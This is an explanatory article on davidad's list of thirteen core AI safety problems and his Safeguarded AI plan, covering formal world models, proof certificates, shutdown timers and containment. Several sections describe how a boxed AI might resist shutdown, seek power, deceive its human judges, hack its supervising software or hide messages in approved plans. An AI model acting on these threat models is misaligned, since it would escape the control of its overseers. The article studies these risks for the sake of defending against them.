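# Davidad's "A List of Core AI Safety Problems and How I Hope to Solve Them"

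## The thirteen problems and the plan that is meant to answer them

*A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* is a short post by David "davidad" Dalrymple. He published it on 26 August 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers present and debate their work. Dalrymple gives thirteen reasons why building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could end in catastrophe, and describes how his own plan would address each one.

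Dalrymple is a software engineer with a background in mathematics and neuroscience. According to his CV, he earned a master's degree from MIT at sixteen, co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and was a fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2021 to 2023, where he worked out the plan. He then led a programme based on the plan at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) for almost three years, as ARIA reported in *Term-limited by design* (2026), and he remains its technical adviser.

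Davidad kept going back to a tweet in which he had listed the problems, so he wrote the post to put the list somewhere more permanent. He also added a summary of how his plan would deal with each problem. In 2023 the plan was called Open Agency Architecture (OAA). Davidad later edited the opening to use the newer name, "Safeguarded AI", but the individual answers are still labelled "OAA Solution".

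Much AI safety research aims for an AI whose goals people can trust. Davidad would prefer that too. But in the comments under *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), his first account of the plan, he wrote that he feared such work would not succeed before someone built AI with general human-level abilities. So the plan treats the powerful AI as untrustworthy throughout, and people accept only those of its plans that come with a proof of safety.

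### The plan, step by step

The plan's name and many of its general ideas come from the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. In the older picture, a single agent has internal goals, forms plans that nobody else can read, and acts on them. In an open agency, some models propose many plans, a variety of critics compare them, and separate systems carry out the chosen one within a schedule and a budget. Drexler stresses that these are roles, and that a very capable model could fill any of them. Keeping the roles apart makes the system safer because a flaw in one part does less damage. Davidad keeps this separation and, unlike Drexler, also requires a machine to check the plan against a formal model of the world before anyone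 acts on it.

Supplying clean water is one of the few constructive tasks davidad mentions. He doesn't work through the example, but for a region with a failing water supply, the steps would be roughly as follows.

People begin with a world model, a formal description of how the region can change, written so that humans can check it and a computer can reason about it. AI assistants of about human ability draft most of it from existing science, and people review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. The level of detail varies across the model. It needs the chemistry of disinfection at the treatment works, but rainfall and flow may be enough for the reservoirs. The model need not be complete, as Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The right amount of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system.

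It is hard to justify a single probability for some things, such as how residents will react to a new reservoir. For these, the model contains a set of probability distributions, and the plan has to do well enough under the worst of them. This is usually called Knightian uncertainty, and infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision that works with such sets.

Next, people write a specification, a formal statement of what a plan must achieve and what it must not cause. For the water supply, it might require a certain purity at every tap for a year and forbid deaths along the way. The specification applies to the trajectory, the whole sequence of world states and actions over the period, so a plan cannot pass by reaching a good final state through terrible means. AI assistants help translate the requirements into formal language. Some also look for trajectories that satisfy the specification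 but that people would hate. If an assistant finds a plan that keeps the taps running by drying out the farms upstream, people add a clause to forbid it.

The powerful AI is used only at this point. It runs inside a sealed computer and searches for a policy, which is a rule (often a neural network) that chooses actions, such as opening a valve or dosing a tank, based on what has been observed. It must also find a proof certificate, a mathematical object showing that the policy meets the specification with at least a stated probability in every model in the set. Finding the certificate may take superhuman ingenuity, but checking it does not. A small program that engineers have themselves proved correct does the checking.

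If the certificate fails, the policy stays in the box. If it passes, stakeholders still read reports on what the policy would do and decide together whether to release it. A released policy runs for a limited time and then shuts down. While it runs, it delegates small jobs, such as running a single pump, to narrower systems with shorter time limits. After the shutdown, people can revise the specification and start again.

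People therefore need to understand the world model and the specification, but not the AI's plan or the AI that produced it. Davidad thinks this is feasible because scientific principles and requirements are generally far simpler than engineering blueprints.

Water is one of the plan's more modest goals. Davidad's larger aim is a pivotal process, a course of action that ends the period in which someone could cause an AI catastrophe. Kolly and Segerie mention "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" as examples of what the stakeholders might have to choose between. Success would allow time for the harder work of giving AI good values, which davidad leaves for later.

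### The list

Few of the thirteen problems are davidad's own discoveries. He cites earlier work for most of them, from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge to papers on reward hacking. For the problem that humanlike minds may be dangerous, he writes only "Joseph Stalin". Other researchers have since used the list without the plan. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third edition of an annual survey of the field, sorts research agendas by the problems that each might help with. The table shows how many agendas the review lists for each problem, next to davidad's answer. The column showing which part of the plan addresses each problem is simplified, since several answers draw on more than one part.

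| | Problem in plain words | Davidad's answer | Part that does the work | Agendas in Shallow Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human values are hard to write down, and small errors can be disastrous | Specify the absence of catastrophe and a few bounded tasks | Specification | 24 |
| 2 | An AI with a goal has reason to resist shutdown or correction | Use a shutdown timer in place of a shutdown button | Specification | 6 |
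| 3 | Ending the danger itself takes dangerous capabilities | Accept this; agree the aims internationally and control computing hardware | Politics | 1 |
| 4 | Goals learned in training can go wrong in new situations | Prove bounds that hold across the whole model | Proof | 29 |
| 5 | Almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek power | Cap the score and penalise departures from the status quo | Specification | 8 |
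| 6 | The plans needed may be too complex for anyone to understand | Let people check the specification and a machine check the plan | Proof | 0 |
| 7 | A superintelligence can fool the people who judge it | Audit formal specifications, not the apparent results of plans | Specification | 26 |
| 8 | A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | Verify the computing environment and the checkers first | Containment | 13 |
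| 9 | Humans cannot be full parties to a bargain among superintelligences | Keep the AI boxed and extract only bounded plans | Containment | 3 |
| 10 | An AI with a humanlike mind may still be dangerous | Do not rely on humanlike minds for transformative tasks | Proof | 3 |
| 11 | Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | Near-global compute thresholds, with monitoring | Politics | 3 |
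| 12 | A boxed AI may smuggle itself out | Limit the complexity of plans, guard the site, erase data under attack | Containment | 8 |
| 13 | The process must be fair to everyone | Bargain over everyone's models and specifications | Politics | 4 |

Problem 2 concerns a lack of corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Problem 9 rests on the idea that superintelligences with different goals might merge them into a compromise, a "values handshake", in which humans would have no say. The compute threshold in problem 11 is a legal limit or duty that applies once a developer uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model. Problem 12 is that an AI could hide messages to the outside world in an innocent-looking plan, or trick a member of staff into helping it.

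Three of the thirteen answers depend on politics, and no progress in mathematics would provide them. Even the best proofs would not help if a rival deployed an unsafe system first.

The counts in the last column are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and Shallow Review describes the matching of agendas to problems as a "best guess". Even so, problems 1, 4 and 7 account for 79 of the 128 assignments, while of the two problems about what a pivotal process would require, problem 3 has one and problem 6 has none. Not even davidad's own agenda is matched to problem 6, though his answer to it is the centre of his plan. These two problems may be neglected, or many researchers may not think anyone should attempt a pivotal process, in which case the problems hardly arise for them. The reviewers call the problems "noncanonical" and attribute them to one "orthodox" view of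 the field.

Problem 13 drew the longest dispute under davidad's post. He proposes that a solver look for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. His fallback if no agreement is reached is a "random dictator", a lottery whose winner decides. A commenter objected that a handful of fanatics who want a powerful AI to torture heretics could then extort concessions from everyone else, who would fear that a fanatic might win. Davidad replied that the winner may choose only among Pareto improvements, outcomes that leave nobody worse off than a world without superintelligence. The commenter answered that two fanatics could then block everything. If each counts any benefit to a heretic as a loss, and between them they regard everybody as a heretic, no permitted outcome makes anyone's life better. The objection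 seems right. A workable version would have to discount some preferences about how other people live, and the solver cannot decide which ones to discount.

### Four assumptions

In the 2022 post davidad named four assumptions and wrote that, if all of them held, he thought the plan would work.

The first, which he called the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, is that developers can train a world model accurate enough to end the period of acute risk while human experts still collectively understand all of it. Davidad admitted that this was speculative. He thought the project would be among the largest in the history of science but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider, which one reader of Kolly and Segerie's post found very implausible. Human understanding may limit the project more than cost does. The model is supposed to use infra-Bayesian mathematics, and according to Kolly and Segerie,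 Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop the theory, believed that only three people in the world fully understood its founding texts.

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns the specification. Under this hypothesis, there is a set of features that people can understand and that available technology can keep near zero, and if a trajectory keeps them all there, humanity very probably survives. Davidad compares this to protecting one's hearing. A person who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

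The model-checking feasibility hypothesis is that a verified algorithm could establish reliable bounds on what a trained policy will do in the world model. Clever AI may speed up the search for a proof, but it must not be able to get a false proof accepted. The hypothesis also requires the method to arrive soon enough that a coalition able to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it.

Davidad was "pretty confident" of the last assumption, the time-bounded optimization thesis, which says that developers can train an AI to perform well within a fixed period without locking in the future beyond it. The length of that period is less settled. In 2022 he allowed the top-level policy "some number of decades", but four months later Kolly and Segerie used a week as an example. The difference matters for the specification because a rough list of harms that is good enough for a week may miss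 something that builds up over thirty years.

Davidad argued that if any of the four proved false, people would notice before deployment and the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, because no policy leaves the box without a certificate, but less convincing for the world model and the specification. If the model omits a mechanism, or the specification omits a harm, a proof can still succeed and the checker will accept it. The policy is then deployed with a guarantee about a world that differs from the real one. Davidad's defences against this may turn out to be good, but they are not proofs. They are human review, assistants that search for surprising trajectories, and a set of models wide enough to include something close to the truth.

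Even if the plan failed without doing harm, trying it would use up time. Kolly and Segerie expected that the plan could start only when AI was already close to human level, and that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year during the work.

When a reader of the 2023 post worried that parts of the mathematics were unfinished and might never run efficiently at the necessary scale, Davidad agreed. He wrote that OAA was more a research agenda, with a story about how its results would fit together, than a finished design that engineers could follow. "Even I think it's only about 30% likely to work in time," he added. He did not give separate odds for the technical and political parts. He said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan, but that finding one was still an open problem.

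## Asking for a bounded task instead of human values

The first problem on davidad's list is that human values are hard to write down and small errors can be disastrous. Some researchers hope to avoid writing them down by using coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on the result. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad leaves that for later. He would first ask an AI to avoid catastrophe and do a few limited tasks, then use the time gained to work on values with less at stake.

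Davidad expects even the smaller target to take a lot of effort. He thinks the hard part is connecting human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI can act. If "death" has no definition in terms of bodies and chemistry, a policy could meet a requirement to avoid it and still kill people. AI assistants would therefore help to formalise the links between levels of description, from quantum chemistry up to the atmosphere, so that every term in a requirement has a physical meaning. He bases the definitions on physics because physical laws will probably still hold after powerful AI has changed everything else.

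One reader asked how long the absence of catastrophe should last. Suppose nanobots took the world apart and fed recordings of it into a vast computation. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral worth of the computation, so a permanent rule would need the theory of value that davidad wants to postpone. A temporary rule avoids the question, but an unfriendly AI could wait for it to expire. The reader suggested that the protecting system might block every powerful AI that human experts had not approved, perhaps with a cryptographic signature. Davidad confirmed that he meant something like this. His "absence of catastrophe" therefore includes policing all other advanced AI for a while, which is a much larger task than supplying clean water.

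Asking only for bounded tasks also addresses two other problems on the list. Humans do not need to be included in a bargain among superintelligences if those systems stay boxed and people take from them only limited plans that respect human boundaries. Davidad notes that this could work even if the AI never valued humans for their own sake. The plan also does not depend on giving the AI a humanlike mind, which would not guarantee good behaviour.

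### Harm as the crossing of a boundary

Davidad would like to protect a whole person the way the 80-decibel limit protects hearing, and his candidate for the limit is the boundary between a person and their surroundings. He builds on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The main mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. A person's skin and senses are a rough example.

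A system can respect a boundary without knowing what the person inside wants. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, a LessWrong post, uses the example of a bacterium, which survives only while its membrane holds. Violence and pandemics reach people from outside, so a rule against crossing boundaries covers them. Cancer grows inside the boundary, and a system that tried to cure it would have to cross the boundary itself, so davidad told Kolly and Segerie that the plan probably could not be used to stop people dying of cancer. He accepts this limitation because the rule only has to make humanity's survival very likely.

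In 2022 davidad imagined a "night watchman", an AI that would give its citizens basic security and nothing more. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), which collects his remarks on the subject, describes how the AI would score a possible future. It would look at the citizen who fared worst, counting both violations of that person's boundary and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources, so benefits to millions could not make up for an injury to one person. In a dialogue in February 2024, davidad said he aimed to forbid harm, disrespect for people's autonomy and, most ambitiously, their exclusion from cooperation. He borrowed these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity.

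The proposal then depends on what counts as crossing a boundary. Davidad's definition compares two models of a person. In the ordinary model, outside events affect the mind only through familiar routes such as the senses. The other model has the same variables but allows any outside event to affect anything inside. An action crosses the boundary if it makes the ordinary model's predictions worse, relative to the other model's, than they would have been without the action. A commenter on the LessWrong post tested the idea with seven cases, and davidad answered each one.

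| Action | Does it cross a boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all of a person's food sources | Almost surely not | The specification must ask for food separately |
| Keeping a cure from someone who is dying | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
| Encasing an occupied house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk out into the street |
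| Giving away food that the person would have bought | Probably not | The person can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade to someone whom an advert has swayed | Definitely not | The trader did not create the weakness |
| Showing the person that advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works like ordinary human influence |

Without the few constructive tasks, an AI could starve everyone without crossing any boundary. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a comment under Kolly and Segerie's post, describes a slower version in which an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. One reader replied that the AI would have broken a promise, and that this is a kind of theft, but this reply fails if the AI never promised anything. Davidad's approach would require clean water, food and a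 hospitable atmosphere in the specification. That would rule out the AI stopping maintenance within any one run. It might not rule out the growing dependence, since each short run could meet the specification and still leave people slightly less able to look after themselves.

Rules that protect boundaries can also forbid too much. Davidad gave the example of an overzealous protector that would stop a surgery even though the patient had consented. He hoped that Critch's idea of "boundary protocols" would allow for consent, but in early 2024 he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

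Other commenters doubted that any definition would work. One pointed out that an enemy could hurt someone without touching their boundary, by creating minds that person would care about and secretly tormenting them. Another suspected that every precise definition would either leave easy ways to destroy a person or draw boundaries so wide that people constantly crossed each other's. Nobody in the discussion proved this, and davidad's purpose doesn't require a rule against every cruelty. The automated economy example is more serious for him because everyone dies in it.

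### A timer in place of a button

An AI that expects endless rewards has a strong reason to avoid being switched off. Even a tiny risk of shutdown, multiplied by everything the AI could gain from the universe's resources, might justify taking over the world first. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for a design with a shutdown button that the AI would try neither to protect nor to press, but they reportedly gave up. Davidad replaces the button with a time limit and makes shutting down by the deadline worth more to the AI than completing the task.

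Suppose a task lasts T steps and pays between a and b at each step. The gap between the best and worst possible totals is W = T(b − a). Davidad adds a reward of C × W for having shut down by the end, where C is greater than 1. Let q be the probability that the best policy shuts down in time. That policy earns at most Tb from the task and, on average, qCW from the timer. Now suppose that some other policy is certain to shut down. It earns at least Ta + CW, even if it does the task as badly as possible. The best policy cannot earn less than this, so

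Tb + qCW ≥ Ta + CW.

Moving Ta to the left and dividing by W gives 1 + qC ≥ C, and therefore

q ≥ 1 − 1/C.

If a pump controller can earn a reward between 0 and 1 each minute for an hour, W is 60. With C = 100, shutting down on time is worth 6,000, and the best policy does so with a probability of at least 99%. Each percentage point of risk that it doesn't shut down on time lowers the expected reward by 60, which is the entire difference between doing its task perfectly and doing it as badly as possible.

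When a reader asked what would stop the AI from persuading people to ignore the timer, davidad replied that nothing after the deadline affects its reward. The AI would therefore gain nothing from extra time. This assumes the policy pursues the reward, and davidad relies on formal verification to exclude policies that have learned some other goal.

Before the deadline, the AI can still have reason to defend itself. In Davidad's example, a robot with ten minutes to fold laundry has no use for a takeover that needs a day. But if it could protect itself from shutdown in two minutes, and thought the risk of an early shutdown was above 20%, doing so might be worthwhile. The researcher John Wentworth added that someone with longer-term aims could offer the robot help now in return for actions that further those aims later. Davidad agreed. He also accepted a commenter's point that a timer is hardly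 corrigibility, since the operator has no say during the run. People can change course afterwards only if the specification has kept most of them "physically and mentally intact".

The same commenter questioned the assumption that some policy is certain to shut down. An AI can never be sure that its clock is right or that it has fully stopped, so it might build a successor to complete the shutdown, and the successor would go on acting in the world. Davidad replied that a realistic chance of failure, ε, would probably not make this worthwhile, provided the designers did not set C so high that 1 − 1/C exceeded 1 − ε. The arithmetic partly supports him. Removing the chance of failure is worth εCW. If ε is one in a thousand, that is a tenth of W when C is 100 and all of W when C is 1,000. But the commenter answered that an AI with its task finished and half a day left would have nothing better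 to do, so even a small gain might be enough. In 2025 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed instead to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that they would not give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown.

Davidad thought the timer would probably work well with a rule that stops the AI from trying harder once it has done well enough. His scoring rule for the main plan includes such a limit.

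### A score that does not reward extra power

Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Davidad proposes defining the score so that a search can find a plan that reaches the maximum, after which more power can't raise the score.

The measure of success needs an upper and a lower limit, or it could record only whether a catastrophe happened. Without limits, a small chance of an enormous score could outweigh everything else. The measure should cover the whole trajectory, like the rest of the specification.

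These rules are not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Even if success is a simple yes or no, an AI can usually raise the probability of success from 99% to 99.9% by gaining more control. Davidad therefore gives the AI no credit for raising the probability above a cap, such as 98%. But the easiest plan that reaches the cap might still involve taking over a government, so he also subtracts a penalty for divergence from the status quo, meaning what would have happened if no powerful AI had acted.

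The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Let p be a plan's chance of success and D its divergence from the status quo, and let

score = min(p, 0.98) − 0.01·D.

| Plan | p | D | Score without the cap | Score with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.985 | 0.1 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Power-seeking | 0.999 | 0.6 | 0.993 | 0.974 |

Without the cap, the power-seeking plan scores higher because its extra chance of success is worth more than the penalty. The cap removes that advantage, so the penalty makes the plan score lower than the alternative.

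The result depends on some modest plan coming close to the cap. If the best modest plan succeeds only 97% of the time, it scores 0.969 and loses to the power-seeking plan even with the cap. A penalty ten times as heavy would reverse this, with the modest plan scoring 0.96 and the power-seeking plan 0.92. But davidad also wants to use the plan for a pivotal process, and anything that ends the danger from AI will change the world a great deal. The penalty has to be light enough to allow that change and heavy enough to prevent a takeover, and it is unclear whether one number can do both. If success means avoiding a catastrophe, the cap also gives a plan with a 2% risk the same credit as one with a 0.1% risk.

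Davidad points out that penalising divergence from the status quo gives the AI a new incentive to force events to follow its forecast of how the status quo will unfold. For example, if it predicts that a town will vote for a new reservoir, it could lower its penalty by rigging the vote to guarantee that result.

Davidad's remedy is Knightian uncertainty about human decisions. The AI would have to keep divergence low under the worst of many possible accounts of how the residents behave. Suppose the town, if left alone, would vote yes under one account and no under another. Forcing a yes changes nothing in the first case but overturns the town's decision in the second, so its worst-case divergence is large. Leaving the voters alone causes no divergence in either case, so it is the best choice, as long as the AI compares what happens under each account with what would have happened under that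 same account.

Including a wider range of human behaviour in the model strengthens this protection but makes it harder to guarantee results. If the model includes the possibility that residents wreck the pumps, no plan that leaves the residents alone can guarantee water at every tap. The modellers would have to exclude some behaviour, and the AI might then benefit from preventing people from doing anything the model excludes.

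### Persuasion and the meaning of divergence

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, raised the possibility of AI-driven propaganda that leaves everyone "effectively insane", a catastrophe that seems especially hard to specify. A specification that forbids it would have to distinguish good arguments from manipulation. Dai thought this might require a complete theory of human values, or of how to do philosophy correctly. If so, the plan would have to solve the problem it was meant to avoid.

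Davidad replied that the boxed superintelligence can only offer a policy and a proof that the policy meets the specification, so it has no chance to argue about values. People settle the moral questions earlier, with assistants no smarter than themselves. He conceded that if someone added a detailed model of how human brains respond to language, the resulting policy would probably include attempts to persuade people once it was released. He counted this as deliberate misuse, which the political parts of the plan have to prevent. Without such a model, he expected the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour to steer the search away from propaganda.

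Dai then asked how davidad would define divergence. Any useful action has side effects. A new reservoir changes where people work and whom they meet, and within a few years their lives may be very different from the ones they would have led. If the measure counts all of these effects, every plan looks terrible. The measure must distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence if it is to ignore these effects but still count propaganda. The thread contains no definition from davidad. Another reader suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary because the world would already have agreed to follow the plan, but admitted that this did not directly answer the question.

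Boundaries do not fill the gap yet. In his answer about the advert, davidad called persuasion a weak point of the concept, because familiar advertising is "already pretty bad" and would still count as normal influence. He suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Sandboxed AIs of human ability would reject any action they could interpret as a message. This seems the safest of his ideas, but it would make the plan much less useful. Kolly and Segerie list talking with a patient among the jobs for the plan's narrow systems, and one of their examples of a pivotal process is a very persuasive chatbot.

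### Whose requirements count

Davidad also wants the specification to be fair. Once stakeholders had submitted their models and requirements, the system would train several policies and calculate how much each stakeholder could expect to gain from each. The solver would then pick the Nash bargaining solution, which is the policy with the largest product of the stakeholders' expected gains.

The gains depend on what happens if the stakeholders fail to agree. Suppose a city and the farmers around it would both get 0 without an agreement. Policy A gives the city 9 and the farmers 1, while policy B gives each of them 4. The products of their gains are 9 and 16, so the solver chooses B. Now suppose the farmers would get −8 without an agreement, because the city might seize all the water. Their gains rise to 9 under A and 12 under B. The products become 81 and 48, so the solver chooses A, and the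 threat has reduced what the farmers get from 4 to 1.

A few fanatics could have exploited an unrestricted random dictator rule this way. Limiting the winner to Pareto improvements, as davidad later did, removes the threat. The economist Andrés Salamanca analyses a similar rule for bargaining, in which each party has an equal chance of becoming dictator, provided the others are still willing to take part. But requiring that no one be made worse off gives everyone a veto, so two fanatics are enough to block every improvement.

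Giving fewer people a veto creates a different danger, because they could agree to harm those who don't have one. The commenter who raised the fanatics imagined a bargain between only two people. Bob thinks that half of humanity are heretics who deserve to suffer, and Dave wants the average life to go as well as possible. They could agree on a future in which the heretics suffer terribly and everyone else lives wonderfully, since both would consider it an improvement.

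A real bargain would have to involve representatives, so it matters a great deal who they are. Kolly and Segerie asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, and how anyone would weight them or measure their losses. Davidad replied that the plan must include something substantive about who holds bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. The commenter proposed giving each person real influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. A heretic could then object to Bob's wish to see heretics suffer before that wish entered the bargain. The commenter admitted that the idea was underspecified and would leave many borderline cases.

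## Proving a plan safe before it leaves the sealed computer

Once the stakeholders have agreed on a specification, someone has to establish that a policy meets it. Testing can't establish this, because a policy can pass every test and still have learned the wrong goal, which is Problem 4 on davidad's list. For example, the controller of a water treatment works might have learned to keep the purity sensor's reading high, when the engineers wanted it to keep the water pure. No test will reveal the difference as long as the sensor works.

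More tests would not help much. A plant with 40 valves, each open or closed, has about a trillion possible settings, so a million tests would cover about one in a million of them. A proof can cover them all, just as we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even without trying every pair. Davidad wants a proof of this kind about a policy, covering every state in the world model. In the questions and answers under his 2022 post, he wrote that such a proof would rule out behaviour that breaks the specification, whatever had caused it. He expects the proof to put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe, not to show that one is impossible, since an unlucky coincidence can always happen.

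Davidad's answer to problem 6 is to have people check the model and the specification while a machine checks the plan. This also helps with problem 7, that a superintelligence can fool its human judges. If developers train an AI on people's ratings of its plans, a plan that only looks good gets the same reward as one that is good, so the training can teach the AI to deceive. Davidad keeps human ratings out of the training. People still watch simulations of what a policy would do, but only to find safety requirements they forgot to write down.

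Formal statements are hard to read too, and davidad admitted that people judge them badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He hoped that the best descriptions would turn out to be surprisingly short. He also pointed to Google, where by his account at least three people have reviewed each of several billion lines of code. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because Google's engineers can usually fix a missed error after it causes trouble, and no superintelligence has been searching for a plan that exploits it.

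### A world model in layers

Kolly and Segerie compare the world model to a combination of Google Earth, a city simulation game and a space flight simulation game. Its lowest layer is quantum chemistry. Higher layers cover larger things such as cells, machines, the weather and society, each with its own laws. Davidad leaves out more fundamental physics because a policy that passes the check should be cautious enough to avoid risky physics experiments.

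No computer could simulate even one room molecule by molecule, so each layer passes only a summary to the layer above. In the water example, the chemical layer might supply the rate at which chlorine kills bacteria at a given temperature. The layer for the treatment works uses that rate without modelling any molecules, and the layer for the town uses only the probability that unsafe water reaches the taps.

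Joining the layers is difficult because scientists describe them with different kinds of mathematics. Some models change in steps and others continuously, and only some involve chance. Davidad has been looking in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate to each other, for a single framework that covers them all.

Every summary loses detail, so the model gives ranges where it cannot justify exact numbers. Suppose that under some policy the daily chance of a catastrophe could be anything between 0 and 0.0001. The worst case takes the upper limit every day, and over 100 days this gives

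1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. If the specification allows a 1% risk, the policy just passes.

Now suppose the modellers save computing time by using broader categories. For instance, they group all water temperatures between 5 and 15 degrees together and have to allow for the worst temperature in the group. If this doubles the upper limit to 0.0002, the worst case over 100 days rises to about 2% and the checker rejects the policy. The policy and the waterworks are the same as before, and the coarser model is still correct, but it is too imprecise to show that the policy is safe.

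A commenter under the 2023 post doubted that this could ever work for the real world, because there would be too many states. Dividing each of three quantities into ten ranges gives a thousand combinations, and with twenty quantities there are 10^20. Davidad agreed that computing time trades off against the tightness of the result, and said he did not expect existing methods to scale well. He hoped AI would find cleverer proofs that don't have to divide the whole world into one enormous grid.

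### How a certificate limits the risk

One kind of proof that davidad mentions uses a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. Someone has to find a function V that gives every state of the world a number and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every catastrophic state.
- From any other state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

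The probability that a catastrophe ever happens is then at most the starting value of V. If we imagine the world freezing as soon as a catastrophe occurs, the average of V over possible histories never rises above that starting value. V is at least 1 in histories that have ended in catastrophe and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least the probability that a catastrophe has happened so far.

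Take a reservoir that is too large ever to fill and holds k units of water. Under the policy, the level rises by one unit each day with a probability of at least 2/3, and otherwise falls by one. The catastrophe is an empty reservoir. Let V(k) = (1/2)^k, which equals 1 when k is 0. If the probability of a rise is exactly 2/3, the average value on the next day is

2/3 · (1/2)^(k+1) + 1/3 · (1/2)^(k−1) = (1/2)^k,

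the same as today's. If a rise is more likely than that, the average goes down. A reservoir that starts with seven units therefore has at most a 1 in 128 chance of ever running dry, which is about 0.8%. The checker needs to look only one day ahead from each level, yet the result holds for all time and for every probability in the range.

If the modellers decide that the chance of a rise could be as low as 60%, the average value of V goes up by a tenth each day in the worst case, and the certificate fails. No other function could certify the policy either, because the true risk in that case is (2/3)^7, or about 5.9%.

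In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained neural networks to act as V for more realistic systems. They also required V to fall on average until the system reaches its target, so the certificate covers completing the task as well as avoiding harm. Davidad expects to combine several kinds of argument in a new proof language.

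### Keeping the AI in and its messages out

Checking a proof gives little assurance if the AI can tamper with the checker, which is problem 8 on Davidad's list. He proposes verifying the whole computing environment before anyone trains a dangerous model in it. He cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as a demonstration that software can isolate a program securely. Another example is seL4, a small operating system core (or kernel) that controls what other programs can access. According to *PROMISE* (2026), seL4's developers produced the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification.

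Engineers can write the checker's own proof by hand in a proof assistant such as Lean, which avoids an endless chain of checkers. The computer must run deterministically so that the AI cannot learn about the outside world from variations in timing. Davidad concedes that extending this to the hardware that runs advanced AI would take a lot of engineering.

Part of problem 12 is that the AI could hide messages in an approved plan. Davidad would prevent this by limiting the plan's complexity. If a million plans would pass the check, the AI's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information, enough for a few letters. A plan with billions of adjustable numbers could conceal far more.

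Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggested a stricter rule in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI would also have to prove that its solution is the only one, so it could communicate only through its choice of whether to answer. This might work for a mathematical puzzle, but a neural network is rarely the only solution, because slightly changing one of its numbers usually leaves its behavior almost the same. Designers would need an extra rule for picking one version, or would have to accept a looser limit. A commenter added that the time or energy the AI spends on an answer could also carry information.

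### What verification can do so far

Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify neural networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. Much of the gain came from branch and bound, in which a program calculates limits on the network's output for a whole region of inputs and splits the region wherever the limits are too loose. Proofs are harder for a network that controls something than for a network alone, because they must also account for how each action changes the next situation.

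A small experiment shows the difficulty. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained a policy to cross nine rooms without touching the walls while random noise disturbed its movements. The world model had only two variables, horizontal and vertical position. Even so, the policy sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier could not certify it. The researchers then split the journey into shorter moves and allowed four hours for each. The guaranteed probability of success was 75.1% for one move and 57.7% for another. Such guarantees multiply, so three moves at 72% each would leave only 37% for the journey. The policies may succeed much more often in practice, but a safety check can rely only on the proven probability.

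Researchers have handled much larger systems when they could exploit some special structure. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) applied neural certificates to 194 chip design problems. They trained a network on random runs of a circuit, then used a solver to check whether the certificate held for every possible run. If it didn't, the solver returned a counterexample for more training. For any time limit under five hours, their method solved on average 11% more problems than the leading commercial tool.

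In November 2026, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, reported certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method applies to monotone systems, in which raising one quantity never lowers another later on. For example, more cars entering a road network never mean fewer cars further along. The verifier can therefore check a limited number of extreme cases instead of every possible one. The researchers point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so the restriction is less severe than it seems. Even so, people would be hard to model this way, because news of a water shortage, for instance, may make some residents save water and others hoard it.

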